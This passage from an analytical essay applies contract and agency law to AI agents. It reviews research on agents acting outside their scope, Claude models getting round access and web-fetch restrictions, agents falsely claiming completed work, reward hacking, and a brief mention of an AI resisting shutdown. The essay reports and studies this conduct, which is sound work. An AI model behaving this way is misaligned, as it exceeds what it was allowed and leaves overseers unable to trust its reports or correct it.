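The difference was smaller in the main set of 500 scenarios, where the researchers also varied the wording, the files and the number of distractions. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 went out of scope in 14.4% of runs when the prompt did not mention the boundary and in 11.8% when it marked some things as off limits. That difference could easily be due to chance. In one run with an explicit boundary, a different product running the same model deleted a file marked "do not delete". Writing the limits down can help a lot on some tasks,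 but agents sometimes cross written limits too.

People don't always agree on where the limits are either. Two reviewers independently judged 50 of the runs and agreed on 44. One found 15 out-of-scope runs and the other found 19, while the automatic rules flagged 25. A reasonable principal might therefore have accepted some of an agent's apparent errors.

### How much depends on the software

The same model behaves differently in different products, so the model's understanding is only part of the explanation. Qu and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands. Across all models, the rates were 5.4% to 27.7% in the three products they class as permissive and 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands, which they class as asking before it continues. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks than the others, so asking first did not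 obviously reduce task completion.

The paper's appendix shows that the researchers switched off confirmation prompts, including those in OpenHands, so a person approving each step can't have caused the difference. Something else in OpenHands, such as its standing instructions or tools, may have made the models more careful.

*SNARE*, by largely the same researchers, reversed the ranking. Over 10,000 runs with four products and five models, OpenHands had the highest average rate, at 36.2%, while the other three averaged between 11.2% and 16.1%. With Sonnet 4.6, its rate was 42.8%.

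Differences in method help explain the reversal. *SNARE* counts any unrequested file that an agent adds or deletes, even if the user would have been happy with it. It also tests each agent more often on the kinds of scenario it tends to fail, and adds pressure such as an urgent deadline. One added sentence is "Feel free to clean up anything else", which an agent could fairly read as permission. These choices make the test good at finding failures but poor at showing which product an ordinary user should trust.

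In both experiments, the choice of software mattered a great deal. In *SNARE*, it accounted for 56% of the explained variation in rates, compared with 21% for the model and 23% for particular combinations of the two. Only 26 of the 1,000 scenarios produced an out-of-scope result in at least 80% of the combinations tested on them. If models simply couldn't infer the limits, most products would probably fail the same scenarios.

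In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied side effects in more routine programming. They used 115 real software projects to build about 7,400 tasks, such as writing one function, deleting a named file or moving code between files. They checked for 11 kinds of misbehavior, including unrequested changes to files and computer settings. In the tasks that asked for new code, the smolagents agent running GPT-5 altered the function's existing description in 50.5% of cases, compared with 2.2% for Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5.

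Do and colleagues call these "action-control failures" rather than failures of knowledge, meaning that the agents misused their tools. When the researchers gave agents guidelines about common misbehavior and tools designed to prevent it, average misbehavior fell by 52% for smolagents and 32% for OpenHands, and the agents completed more tasks. This supports changing the tools as well as the model. But the guidelines also gave the agents knowledge, so the combined improvement doesn't by itself show that the agents already knew what to leave alone.

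### Restrictions that agents have already met

An AI agent that runs into a limit doesn't need to infer that the limit exists. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. In two of them, Claude worked around a restriction: it reached data that was available only with an access token or for a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. The other two were exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

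Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effect on the outside world. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Anthropic describes examples rather than measuring a rate, so they don't show how often Claude works around restrictions.

An agent that meets a restriction still has to infer what it means. A web tool may reject an address because somebody wants to keep the agent out, or because of a fault that the tool's owner would be happy for the agent to work around. A payment page is much more clearly a limit on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that treats both as technical obstacles fails to distinguish what it can't do from what it isn't allowed to do.

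An agent may also recognize the danger and carry on. For an assessment of earlier cybersecurity incidents, published in September, Anthropic edited the record of a run to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. With that change, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. The exercises in those incidents had told the models to conduct a cyberattack, and Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. But Lee and colleagues found something similar in simulated office work. When agents were instructed to persist, nearly all their violations came after they had encountered the rule they broke.

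So the firm can't use a high score on hidden clauses to predict how an AI agent will behave in its database. Arbel and Hoffman's models only answered questions, while Qu and colleagues' agents carried out tasks but weren't separately asked what they thought the user allowed. The agents' 10.8% average is close to the 12% of hidden clauses that the models got wrong, but the tasks and most of the models were different, so the similarity isn't evidence about the cause.

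### Asking first, then watching

A better experiment would test the same model on the same tasks in both ways. Qu and colleagues' 500 scenarios would be a good starting point because they already mark what is out of scope. The experiment could work like this:

1. Several people who know the job decide what the agent may do and when it should stop. They record their answers before any model sees the task. Some limits should be usual and others peculiar to the organisation.
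2. In one session, the researchers describe a particular action to the model and ask whether the user would allow it. They also ask at what point the user would consider the task finished.
3. In a fresh session, they give the model the instruction and the files, and ask it to list any limits or open questions it can see. They don't mention the action.
4. In another fresh session, they give the model its tools and the instruction, and let it work.
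5. In a final session, the model answers the direct questions and then does the work, so the researchers can see whether answering first changes what it does.

The sessions must be separate because a question about the fax column would alert the agent to it. Some tasks should also permit the tempting action. Otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by refusing to touch anything.

The researchers should then match each answer with what the model did on that task, because overall averages can hide the connection between the two. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions about scope correctly and goes out of scope in 17 of the 100 tasks. It misjudged only ten tasks, so in at least seven it answered correctly and still went out of scope. The number could be as high as 17, and the researchers would need the matched results to find it.

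Different results would call for different remedies:

| What the model does | What is probably wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| It gives the wrong answer even when asked directly | It doesn't know what this user wants | More information, or a question to the user |
| It answers correctly, but never lists the limit itself | It doesn't notice the gap | Software that asks about risky actions before they happen |
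| It lists the limit, then crosses it | It doesn't keep to its own answer | Software that blocks the action |

The same comparison would work for stopping. If a model judges that the firm would accept 200 doubtful pairs but then stops with 3,000 left, it understood the end point but didn't work towards it. Testing this would be especially useful because we have learned much more about limits than about end points from existing experiments.

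The cost shouldn't be an obstacle. The 10,000 runs in *SNARE* cost about $1,000 in model fees, and running 500 scenarios through four kinds of session would take 2,000 runs for each model. Newer models might cost more, and the people who set the answers would also need to be paid.

The firm can use a simple version of this method before its clean-up. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that companies could run a draft contract through an agreed model before signing, to see how it would fill each gap. In the same way, software could go through the AI agent's tools and the database's columns and ask the agent what it may do with each. The questions would include "May you email customers?" and "May you clear the fax column?" even if the agent had no doubts about either. Someone at the firm could correct the answers in a few minutes, and the software could then block whatever the firm had ruled out.

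## Can an AI agent judge that its own work is done?

An AI agent that keeps to every limit still has to notice when it has finished. If it can judge this reliably, the firm can let it stop on its own. Otherwise, a person or a program has to confirm that the work is done.

To judge whether its work is done, an agent has to know what finished work would look like and be able to tell whether its own work meets that standard. Researchers have mostly tested the second ability, by giving agents tasks with a clear end and checking whether they notice when they reach it.

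### Reaching the goal and noticing it

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks in simulated houses. In the test, called VIGIL, a model sees only the view from where it stands and isn't told whether its actions worked. It has to end each run with a report such as "success", "fail", "on" or "closed". A program then compares the report with the true state of the house.

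Each run gets two scores. W is 1 if the house is in the required state when the run ends, and 0 otherwise. B is 1 only if W is 1 and the model also ended the run with a correct report. If the task is to turn on a lamp, the scores work like this:

| What the model does | W | B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns on the lamp and reports success | 1 | 1 |
| Turns on the lamp, then wanders about until its steps run out | 1 | 0 |
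| Reports success while the lamp is off | 0 | 0 |
| Reports failure while the lamp is off | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a weakness of B, which gives no credit for an honest report of failure.

Two of the models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of runs. But Doubao's B score was 37.1% and InternVL's was 17.4%. InternVL never reported anything in 201 of the 399 runs where it reached the goal. It mostly kept moving around the house.

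Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite fault and falsely reported success in 69.9% of runs. Its two scores, 25.2% and 21.1%, were close mainly because it seldom reached the goal and so had few successes to leave unreported.

Chen, Fang and colleagues examined false reports of success from ten of the models. Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of these reports came when it had made no progress, meaning it was no nearer the target and had changed nothing relevant to the task. The models may have misread the scene or used "success" as a way to end the run, but the test can't distinguish these explanations.

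The models might also have judged badly because they kept getting stuck. To test this, the researchers told them after each action if they were too far from an object or if their path was blocked, but not whether the task was complete. Four of the ten models then gained 12 to 13 points on B, and the other six gained three points or less. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its runs without a report rose by 8.5, and its B score rose by only 0.9. Feedback on actions apparently helps models that can already recognise success, but doesn't teach models to do so.

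These models now perform well below the best ones, and a lamp seen through a simulated camera is harder to check than a row in a database. The best performer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost only 1.3 points between W and B, so the fault isn't inherent in every model.

### Asking for progress along the way

Wang and colleagues tested whether models can track their progress throughout a task. They used an existing set of simulated customer-service tasks, and most of their results come from technical support for a telecom company. The model had to end every message to the customer with one of four tags, which indicated that it was gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. Software determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation and checking the state of the simulated system. Before the model acted, the software accepted either of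 the first two tags, because they can't be told apart from the system's state.

Eleven models ran the full set of telecom tasks, and four of them usually left out the tag. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 usually included it. Their tags were right at least 90% of the time before they acted and at least 87% after the task was complete, but only 6% to 12% in between. Among models that struggled mid-task, most wrong tags named a stage the model had already passed, and 10% to 18% announced completion.

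Some newer models have the reverse problem of not recognizing that a task is finished. After the researchers removed some formatting that hid its tags, GPT-6 Astra was right at every checkpoint in the middle of a task but at only 48.1% of checkpoints after completion. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 were also less accurate after completion than mid-task. When any of the three models was wrong about a completed task, it named an earlier stage.

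The errors at the end may be less serious than they look. In tasks that didn't end with a transfer to a human, these models named an earlier stage at nearly every checkpoint that came after completion but before the customer had said anything to suggest the problem was solved. The models may have been waiting for the customer to confirm the repair, which many principals would prefer, though the researchers caution that they haven't shown this to be the cause.

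In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote 12 short scenarios, such as moving a meeting and then notifying the participants, and asked models to report their progress at fixed points. Six of the seven models in the main comparison did significantly better when the task was finished than at earlier stages, by 29 to 89 points. The models often left out the report or went straight to the next action, so much of this gap comes from missing reports rather than misjudged progress.

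That may explain why the remedies helped so little. Even telling the models the true stage closed no more than about a sixth of the gap in those six models. Results improved by at most 9.3 points when the models were reminded to report. Changing their reasoning settings replaced some kinds of failure with others.

False reports of completion became much more common when the researchers removed a tool that the model needed for the remaining step and assigned that step to another system. Across nine models, the rate rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, even though the step was still undone. A model might reasonably mean that its own part is complete, but a principal who reads "completed" could easily take it to mean the whole task. If the IT department in the customer records task says it will deal with the archived records itself, the AI agent should report that its own part is finished and that the archive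 isn't.

Wang and colleagues recommend checking a model's progress report against an independent record of the task wherever one exists.

### Claiming work that never happened

Longer tasks give an AI agent more to misreport. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files. The tasks included auditing the security of a billing service and checking a set of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough for every model to read in full, and the prompts asked each model to explain what its review had covered.

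The researchers counted a file as read if the model had seen a single line that appeared in no other file. Even by this generous standard, the models missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Their final reports on those incomplete reviews fell into three groups:

- 52.8% falsely claimed a complete review.
- 27.5% didn't mention the gap.
- 19.6% admitted that the review was incomplete.

The first two groups make up the 80.4% that the researchers call misleading. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The record of which files a model had opened was already in its context, the text it could draw on when it wrote the report, so it needed no new information to report its coverage honestly.

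The false claims also hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that had opened every file. Runs that reported a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

In another test of six models, requiring each model to share the work with other AI agents helped it cover more files. But when the review was still incomplete, the models failed to disclose that in 83% to 100% of reports, depending on the model.

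Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward a convincing report of success as much as success itself. On a hard or tedious task, claiming to have finished takes much less work than finishing. They didn't test this explanation. They point out that OpenAI, after an earlier model made false claims about its actions, rewarded models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. Its later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training may still have helped, since nobody knows what the figure would have been without it.

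False claims are common in ordinary programming too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. They found that 37.24% of the reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim of any kind about the work. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a developer challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.

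In one of these sessions, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded to the wrong place, so the developer's request was still unfulfilled, but a developer who checked only the tests would have believed the report. Resolving a disputed report took an average of 4.3 more messages from the developer and 12.71 minutes of recorded work by the agent, although half the cases took less than six minutes.

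Yang and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra check reports against the record of the work. It caught 59.7% of unfaithful claims when simply asked to find them, and 87.0% when guided by a list of common errors. With the list, 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A second AI system can therefore be a useful check, but it shouldn't rely on its general impression of a report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that AI judges are more likely to consider a task complete if the agent sounds confident at the end, whatever the real outcome.

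An admission of failure deserves more trust than a claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other AI agents, nine final reports contradicted the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or only partial completion contradicted it. This is a small sample, and GPT-6 Astra's tags show that models can also wrongly report a finished task as unfinished. But if the firm believes a false "not finished", it usually only has to make a further check.

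### Whether newer models are more honest

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes its pre-release tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives some reason for optimism. Anthropic searched its training records for final reports that clearly contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of training tasks, it found them in 0.18% of attempts by Mythos 5.1, compared with 0.59% for the older Opus 4.6. Mythos 5.1 also made fewer false claims of completion than earlier models in simulated test sessions.

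For its earlier system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic asked models to summarise records of coding work that had visibly failed. Older Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did so much less often, though Mythos 5 was slightly worse. Anthropic chose records in which the original model had misled the user, and it acknowledges that the test is short and simple compared with real work.

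The 0.18% and 80.4% rates measure different things. Anthropic counted only clear contradictions, and its total included attempts in which the model had finished the work and so had no gap to disclose. Smyth and colleagues also counted reports that failed to mention a gap, and their 80.4% applies only to incomplete reviews. They designed their tasks to demand thorough reading, so their rates probably don't apply to short, easy jobs. In their tests, Claude Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of its 100 runs.

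Claude models are probably becoming more honest about their work, but the evidence is weaker for long, tedious jobs such as cleaning up 50,000 customer records.

### From a lamp to a customer database

Nearly all these tests have a definite end, even if the model can't see it directly. For example, the lamp is either on or off, and the model has either opened every file or not. The sessions Yang and colleagues studied come closest to open-ended work because the developers set their own tasks. But the researchers compared each claim with the record and didn't ask whether the developer considered the whole job finished.

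The results therefore set only an upper limit on how well we can expect AI agents to judge open-ended tasks. To judge the customer records properly, the agent has to get the facts right, such as whether it compared phone numbers, and also judge how many doubtful pairs the firm would accept. If it gets the facts right in 80% of jobs, it can't get both right in more than 80%. But an agent that always gets the facts right could still be a poor judge of what the firm would accept, so even a perfect score on VIGIL wouldn't show that a model can tell when a database is clean enough.

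An agent that gets the facts wrong may still stop at an acceptable point. The firm might be equally happy with 150 doubtful pairs or 250, so stopping after a miscount might do no harm. The lamp task has no such margin for error. These experiments are therefore strong evidence against relying on an agent's account of what it did, but weaker evidence that it will stop an open-ended task at a bad time.

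### The performer's word in law

In law, the party doing the work can decide to stop, but that decision doesn't settle whether the work is done. Jacob & Youngs considered Kent's house finished, Kent's architect disagreed because of the pipe, and a court decided. Falstaff couldn't end the dispute over its beer sales by declaring that it had made its best efforts. Even a principal with the right to judge the work must do so honestly.

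The law usually protects the principal's chance to check the work and a way to dispute the performer's claim afterwards. It doesn't require someone to inspect every job, and silence can count as acceptance. An AI agent's report should likewise come with enough of the record for the firm to check it, even if the firm usually doesn't.

Training may have biased AI agents towards saying "done" early, like a builder who wants to be paid. But some of the errors in these experiments don't involve that bias. For example, InternVL turned on a lamp and then wandered off, though it had no incentive to do so.

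People hired to do a job rarely make that mistake, because they bill for the work when they finish. A system that copies the law too closely could therefore miss it. A check that runs only when the AI agent claims to be finished, like the one in Evidence-Carrying Termination, would not have run in any of InternVL's 201 unreported successes. Ordinary software should also check the state of the work at intervals, perhaps after every 1,000 records, and ask the firm whether to continue if little work seems to be left.

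### Testing "done" against later judgments

None of these experiments measured whether principals later agree with an AI agent that an open-ended task is finished. Researchers could measure this by testing whether the agent's stated confidence is calibrated. If a calibrated agent says on 200 jobs that it is 90% sure the principal will accept the work, principals should accept about 180 of them.

The tasks should come from principals who need the work, because no one depends on the result of an invented task. Each agent would stop when it considered the job done and estimate the chance that the principal would accept the work. The software would save earlier versions of the work, then have the agent continue on a separate copy. The principal would judge the versions in random order, without seeing the agent's report or estimate.

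Comparing versions would show whether the agent stopped too late or too soon. It stopped too late if the principal would have been just as happy with the version from an hour earlier, and too soon if a later version is better by enough to justify the extra work. The principal should judge the work again after using it for a couple of months, because some mistakes, such as sending a father's invoice to his son, show up only in use.

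Suppose principals accept 164 of the 200 jobs, or 82%. That is too far below 90% to be luck, so the agent is overconfident. With only 20 jobs, 16 acceptances would prove very little. Researchers should also have a second person at the same organisation judge some of the work. If the two people often disagree, even an excellent agent can't satisfy both.

Besides being calibrated, an agent's estimates that its work will be accepted need to be higher for work that principals accept than for work they reject. An agent whose work principals accept 70% of the time could say "70%" after every job and be perfectly calibrated, but the firm wouldn't know which jobs to check.

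The accuracy an agent needs depends on what a mistake costs. If a check costs $20 and would prevent a $500 loss from unfinished work, the firm should skip the check only when fewer than 4% of the agent's "done" reports are wrong. If 18% are wrong, the firm should keep checking. But accuracy may vary by type of work, so the same agent might be wrong about only 2% of its postcode corrections. The firm could let the agent close those jobs itself and have a person confirm the merges.

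## Does law made for human performers fit AI agents?

A firm that lets an AI agent mark its own postcode corrections as finished is treating it like a clerk who has earned some trust. But courts developed their rules on vague tasks for people such as clerks and builders, who know while they work that they can be dismissed or sued. A rule that works well for a builder may therefore fail for an AI agent, even if their instructions have the same gap.

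### The case for the comparison

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a contract with a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behavior. Their argument has five steps:

1. A perfect contract would fix the performer's reward for every action in every possible situation, so the performer would always want to do what the principal wants.
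2. Nobody can write that contract, for the reasons that leave every contract incomplete. Sometimes people also leave a gap on purpose until they know more.
3. Designers have the same trouble with rewards. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The system found that it could score highly by circling the targets without ever finishing the race.
4. People manage with incomplete contracts because the written terms aren't the whole agreement. Law and custom supply the rest.
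5. No reward will ever be complete either, so AI systems will also need a source of missing terms outside the reward.

Suppose someone pays a mover for each box she carries across a room, and there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she expects to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over.

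Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't want designers to add a rule about vases, because whether the vase matters depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment for badly injured patients, nobody will care about the vase, unless those patients consider it sacred. They call instead for research on two tools. One would let an AI system predict which actions a community would condemn in the circumstances, which is different from learning what one user prefers. The other would make the system count that predicted condemnation against an action, as a person with a conscience does. They think outside penalties, such as damages and lost business, would be hard to carry over to AI.

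Language models now have much of the first tool. Arbel and Hoffman's models, for example, usually worked out what a missing clause required. The second tool is less developed, since Lee and colleagues found that agents sometimes break rules they have already seen. The comparison with contracts explains where missing terms come from, but a performer also needs a reason to follow them.

### Deciding beforehand and alone

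After the work has ended, a court hears evidence from both sides and decides whether the builder did enough. An AI agent has to make that decision about its own work while it can still change the records, usually without hearing from anyone who disagrees.

Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, explain when parties should leave a contract term vague for a court to interpret later. They use "proxy" for a fact that a court treats as showing whether someone performed. A contract for a ten-pound widget makes weight a proxy from the start, while a contract for a widget of "merchantable quality" lets the court decide later whether weight matters. Precise terms take more work to write but less to enforce. The parties should choose a precise term if they know things at the start that a court would never learn, and a vague one if the right proxy depends on later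 events.

Eastern Air Lines, for example, agreed to buy jet fuel from Gulf Oil at a price tied to a published figure for crude oil. Government regulation in the 1970s stopped that figure from following the market, and the court refused to choose a substitute. The parties could have avoided this by adding "or any other appropriate index". The promise of "best efforts" in the Falstaff case was more flexible, since it let the trial judge measure Falstaff against two brewers of roughly similar size.

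A court's hindsight can guide a performer only if the facts become clear before the work is due. Suppose the firm asks for "records that suit the new system". If its manual arrives before the AI agent starts, the agent can predict how the firm will judge the result. But if it arrives a month after the agent finishes, the firm will judge the work by requirements the agent couldn't have known, and a precise list would have been fairer and more useful.

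Vague terms are also harder to game. Baseball teams rarely pay a player for each home run, because he would try for home runs when the team needed something else. Bonuses more often depend on honors such as selection for the All-Star team, which reflect his overall play. Scott and Triantis argue that a performer who can't tell which proxy a court will choose often does best by simply doing the job well. The same uncertainty makes faking evidence less worthwhile. If the firm has 20 possible checks on the records and software picks two at random after the agent stops, preparing for any one check helps in only a tenth of jobs.

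All this depends on someone checking the work later. If nobody will, an AI agent told to "do a thorough job" chooses its own proxy for thoroughness, and the vague wording does little to restrain it.

Thomas objects in *Rational Contract Design* that practicing lawyers have hardly heard of this theory and that it ignores how people negotiate. That objection is weaker for AI agents, because the firm writes the instruction without bargaining with the agent and pays for both the writing and the checking. Scott and Triantis's trade-off may therefore describe instructions to software better than it describes contracts.

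### Nothing to lose

Scott and Triantis show how a court can influence a performer even if it makes mistakes. In their example, a seller can give a widget a premium finish for an extra $200, and owes $400 if a court decides that the finish is ordinary. Let p be the chance that the court penalizes a seller who used the ordinary finish, q the chance that it penalizes one who used the premium finish, D the damages and c the extra cost. The seller has a reason to do the better work if

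(p − q)D > c.

If p is 75% and q is 20%, the left side is $220, so the seller pays for the premium finish. But an AI agent pays no damages, so D is zero and the left side is zero however accurate the court is.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) finds this problem throughout agency law. The law and economics of agency rely on incentives before the work, monitoring during it and enforcement afterwards. A bonus doesn't motivate a system that has no use for money, and fines, prison and disgrace don't deter it. A principal can still end the relationship, but Kolt warns that this could be costly if important work depends on the AI agent.

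Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that if developers made an AI agent care about its own money, they would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to control. An agent that valued its own freedom could be even worse, because it might resist shutdown.

Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong fault in AI agents. A chief executive may put personal interests ahead of the shareholders', whereas a customer-service program may misstate company policy because it can't handle an unfamiliar question. That contrast now looks too simple, because Højmark and colleagues found that training made versions of one model increasingly responsive to their estimates of what their grader rewarded. This looks more like a problem of motivation than of competence.

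Training rewards influence a model somewhat as the threat of damages influences people, but they are given before the job begins. A builder worries about being sued over the house he is building. If a firm complains about an agent's bad code merge, the complaint won't change the model unless the developer uses it in later training.

### Who pays for the effort

Work takes a human performer's time and energy, so economists have mostly worried about people doing too little. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarizes the classic account, which Bengt Holmström published in 1982. Suppose two partners split their earnings equally and neither can see how hard the other works. An extra hour of one partner's work would earn the partnership $100, and he values the lost leisure at $60. He would receive only $50, so he doesn't work it. Holmström showed that if the partners must divide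 exactly what they earn, no way of dividing it will generally fix this. They need something else, such as monitoring or penalties.

In the leading cases on effort, Falstaff, J&J and Alexion also lost because they did too little. Contract law has less need for rules against doing too much, because a performer on a fixed price bears the cost of extra work. A builder who keeps sanding a finished floor, for example, isn't paid for the extra time and soon learns to stop.

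An AI agent has different incentives because it bears none of the cost of extra work, such as the $40 the firm pays for another pass in the customer records example. The nearest human equivalent is a consultant who bills by the hour, and a sensible client caps the bill. The agent doesn't profit from extra passes, but a supplier that charges by usage does. So the rule to stop when the next pass isn't worth its cost needs more attention for an AI agent than contract law gives it, and the firm should also cap what it spends.

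AI agents also do too little. Smyth and colleagues found that models skipped files and then claimed a complete review. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) models how this could happen with an agent that uses a computing budget supplied by somebody else and earns a bonus for reporting success. If nobody verifies the outcome, the agent gains the most by always reporting success. The model assumes that the agent prefers less effort, but it would benefit from false reports even without that preference. Contract law is therefore right to guard against premature stopping, although an AI agent may stop early for reasons unrelated to avoiding work.

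### The part nobody measures

Even if effort is no burden to an AI agent, its time and computing budget are limited, so more work on one part of a task can mean less on another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem in people. Teachers paid by test scores may spend more time on the tested skills and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

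They proved a more extreme result about a builder renovating a home. The owner can measure whether the work is on time but not how much care the builder takes. For a fixed wage, the builder will do a certain amount of work and divide his effort between punctuality and care as the owner wishes. But if the owner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all his effort into being punctual. If careless work is worthless to the owner, the best contract has no bonus.

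The same thing could happen with the customer records. Suppose the AI agent has ten hours, and in one hour it can either merge 100 pairs or check 100 merges. A checked merge is worth $2 to the firm, but an unchecked one is worth nothing on average because some merges combine the records of different people.

| What earns the agent a reward | Hours merging | Hours checking | Merges | Value to the firm |
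|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra, so it divides its time as the firm asks | 5 | 5 | 500 | $1,000 |
| The number of merges | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | $0 |

The second run would look twice as productive in a report that counted only merges.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory to AI agents, replacing the private cost of effort with a fixed budget. Let w be the value of one part of the work to the principal and r the reward that the evaluation gives it. Let λ, between 0 and 1, be how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of the principal's real aims. The agent then behaves as if a measured part were worth

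λr + (1 − λ)w

and an unmeasured part only (1 − λ)w. Wang and Huang prove that an unmeasured part never gets more effort than the principal would want, and usually gets less.

They call this inevitable, but it can be small. Suppose the value of merging and of checking each grows with the square root of the hours spent, and every w and r is 1. The best split of ten hours is then five on each. If λ is 0.5, the agent spends eight hours merging and two checking, and the firm loses about 5% of the value. If λ is 0.9, it spends only six minutes checking, and the firm loses about 23%. So developers can gain a lot by reducing λ, even if they can't get it to zero.

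Wang and Huang also assume that effort on one part does not help with the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that rewarding the measured part is more attractive when the two kinds of work support each other. An AI agent that learns to compare names carefully, for example, may get better at both merging and checking.

More tools could make the problem worse. Wang and Huang count at least one thing to evaluate for each tool, plus one for each pair of tools that affect each other. If every pair interacts, four tools give ten things to evaluate and 20 tools give 210. A developer who writes one check per tool covers 40% of them with four tools and less than 10% with 20. However, many of those pairs won't matter to the firm, and one person looking at the finished records can check several things at once.

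Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The firm could have one AI agent merge records and another check the merges, and shouldn't judge the checker by how many it approves.

### One mistake in many copies

Suppose 5% of clerks would clear the fax column without asking. If 1,000 firms each employ their own clerk, about 50 will lose their delivery codes. If all 1,000 use the same AI model, and that model treats the column as obsolete, nearly all of them could lose their codes in the same week. Across many questions, the model might make no more mistakes than the clerks, but each mistake would affect many firms at once.

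Courts deal with one dispute at a time, and a ruling warns other performers to be more careful. That is too slow if hundreds of copies of a model finish before the first warehouse notices a problem. The copies won't always agree, because they work from different instructions and files. Using a different model isn't a complete safeguard, since Arbel and Hoffman found contracts that all six of their models misread.

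Speed has a similar effect within one firm. A clerk who clears fax numbers by hand may have done 200 when someone from the warehouse calls about it. An AI agent can clear them from all 50,000 records before anyone sees the first change. Kolt doubts that people can monitor work at this speed and scale. Other AI agents could do some of the monitoring, but they may have the same faults, and detecting a problem doesn't by itself prevent it.

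Copying can also spread corrections. Gennaioli and Ponzetto modeled contracts with vague clauses that biased judges interpret, in *Optimally Vague Contracts and the Law*. They found that the best contract is still vague, and that using such clauses creates precedents that make later contracts more complete. Precedents accumulate one case at a time, whereas a developer can correct every copy of a model at once. But the correction may be wrong for a firm that does want its fax column cleared, so the developer should try it on a few jobs first.

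### Training the standards in, or holding companies liable

One reply to Kolt's doubts, which Kolt helped develop, is that an AI agent doesn't need to fear punishment if developers train it to respect the law. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe three ways to build law into AI systems. Developers can design a system to obey legal rules, adapt judges' methods of interpretation for situations the rules don't settle, and borrow legal concepts as models for trust and cooperation. They consider this a minimum and don't want it to replace regulation of the companies that develop and use AI.

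Riedl and Desai want developers to train AI agents to be loyal, except when loyalty would mean breaking the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains the legal basis for O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal that AI agents refuse illegal orders. Agency law assumes that legal agents remain answerable for their own violations, so that a principal can't profit by having someone else do the harm. If AI agents didn't refuse illegal orders, a firm could get around this safeguard by giving the illegal work to software that isn't legally answerable.

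Training hasn't yet made compliance with these duties reliable, at least in openly available models. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Dylan Liu (2026) tested 17 such models as negotiators, using duties from agency law such as keeping the principal's secrets and staying within authority. Depending on the model, between 6% and 75% of negotiations succeeded without a breach of the main duties. Of the deals the models made, 48% breached at least one duty, so a completed deal is poor evidence that the agent kept its duties. Programs that followed fixed rules succeeded 92% of the time, which shows that the models had the information they needed. Stronger models may do better, but the result favors having software check each duty where it can.

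The other reply is to hold companies responsible, because they do have money and reputations to lose. Kolt wants the law to divide liability among those who design, operate and use AI agents. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, whom Kolt cites, argue that producers of AI systems may be very sensitive to their reputations and could train the systems to take reputation into account. Liability would restore D in the seller's inequality, though for the supplier rather than the AI agent. The supplier would then have a reason to test its agent more carefully before selling it.

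Liability should work better for some failures than for others. A firm whose customer database is destroyed has lost enough to justify suing, particularly if it has the detailed records that AI agents can keep automatically. A firm that loses $26 on an unnecessary sixth pass will not sue, and may not notice the loss, even if the same thing happens at thousands of other firms. Liability is therefore a weak remedy for ordinary overrun, which is also the error that contract law does least to prevent.

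### How far each answer transfers

| Legal answer: the work is finished when… | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
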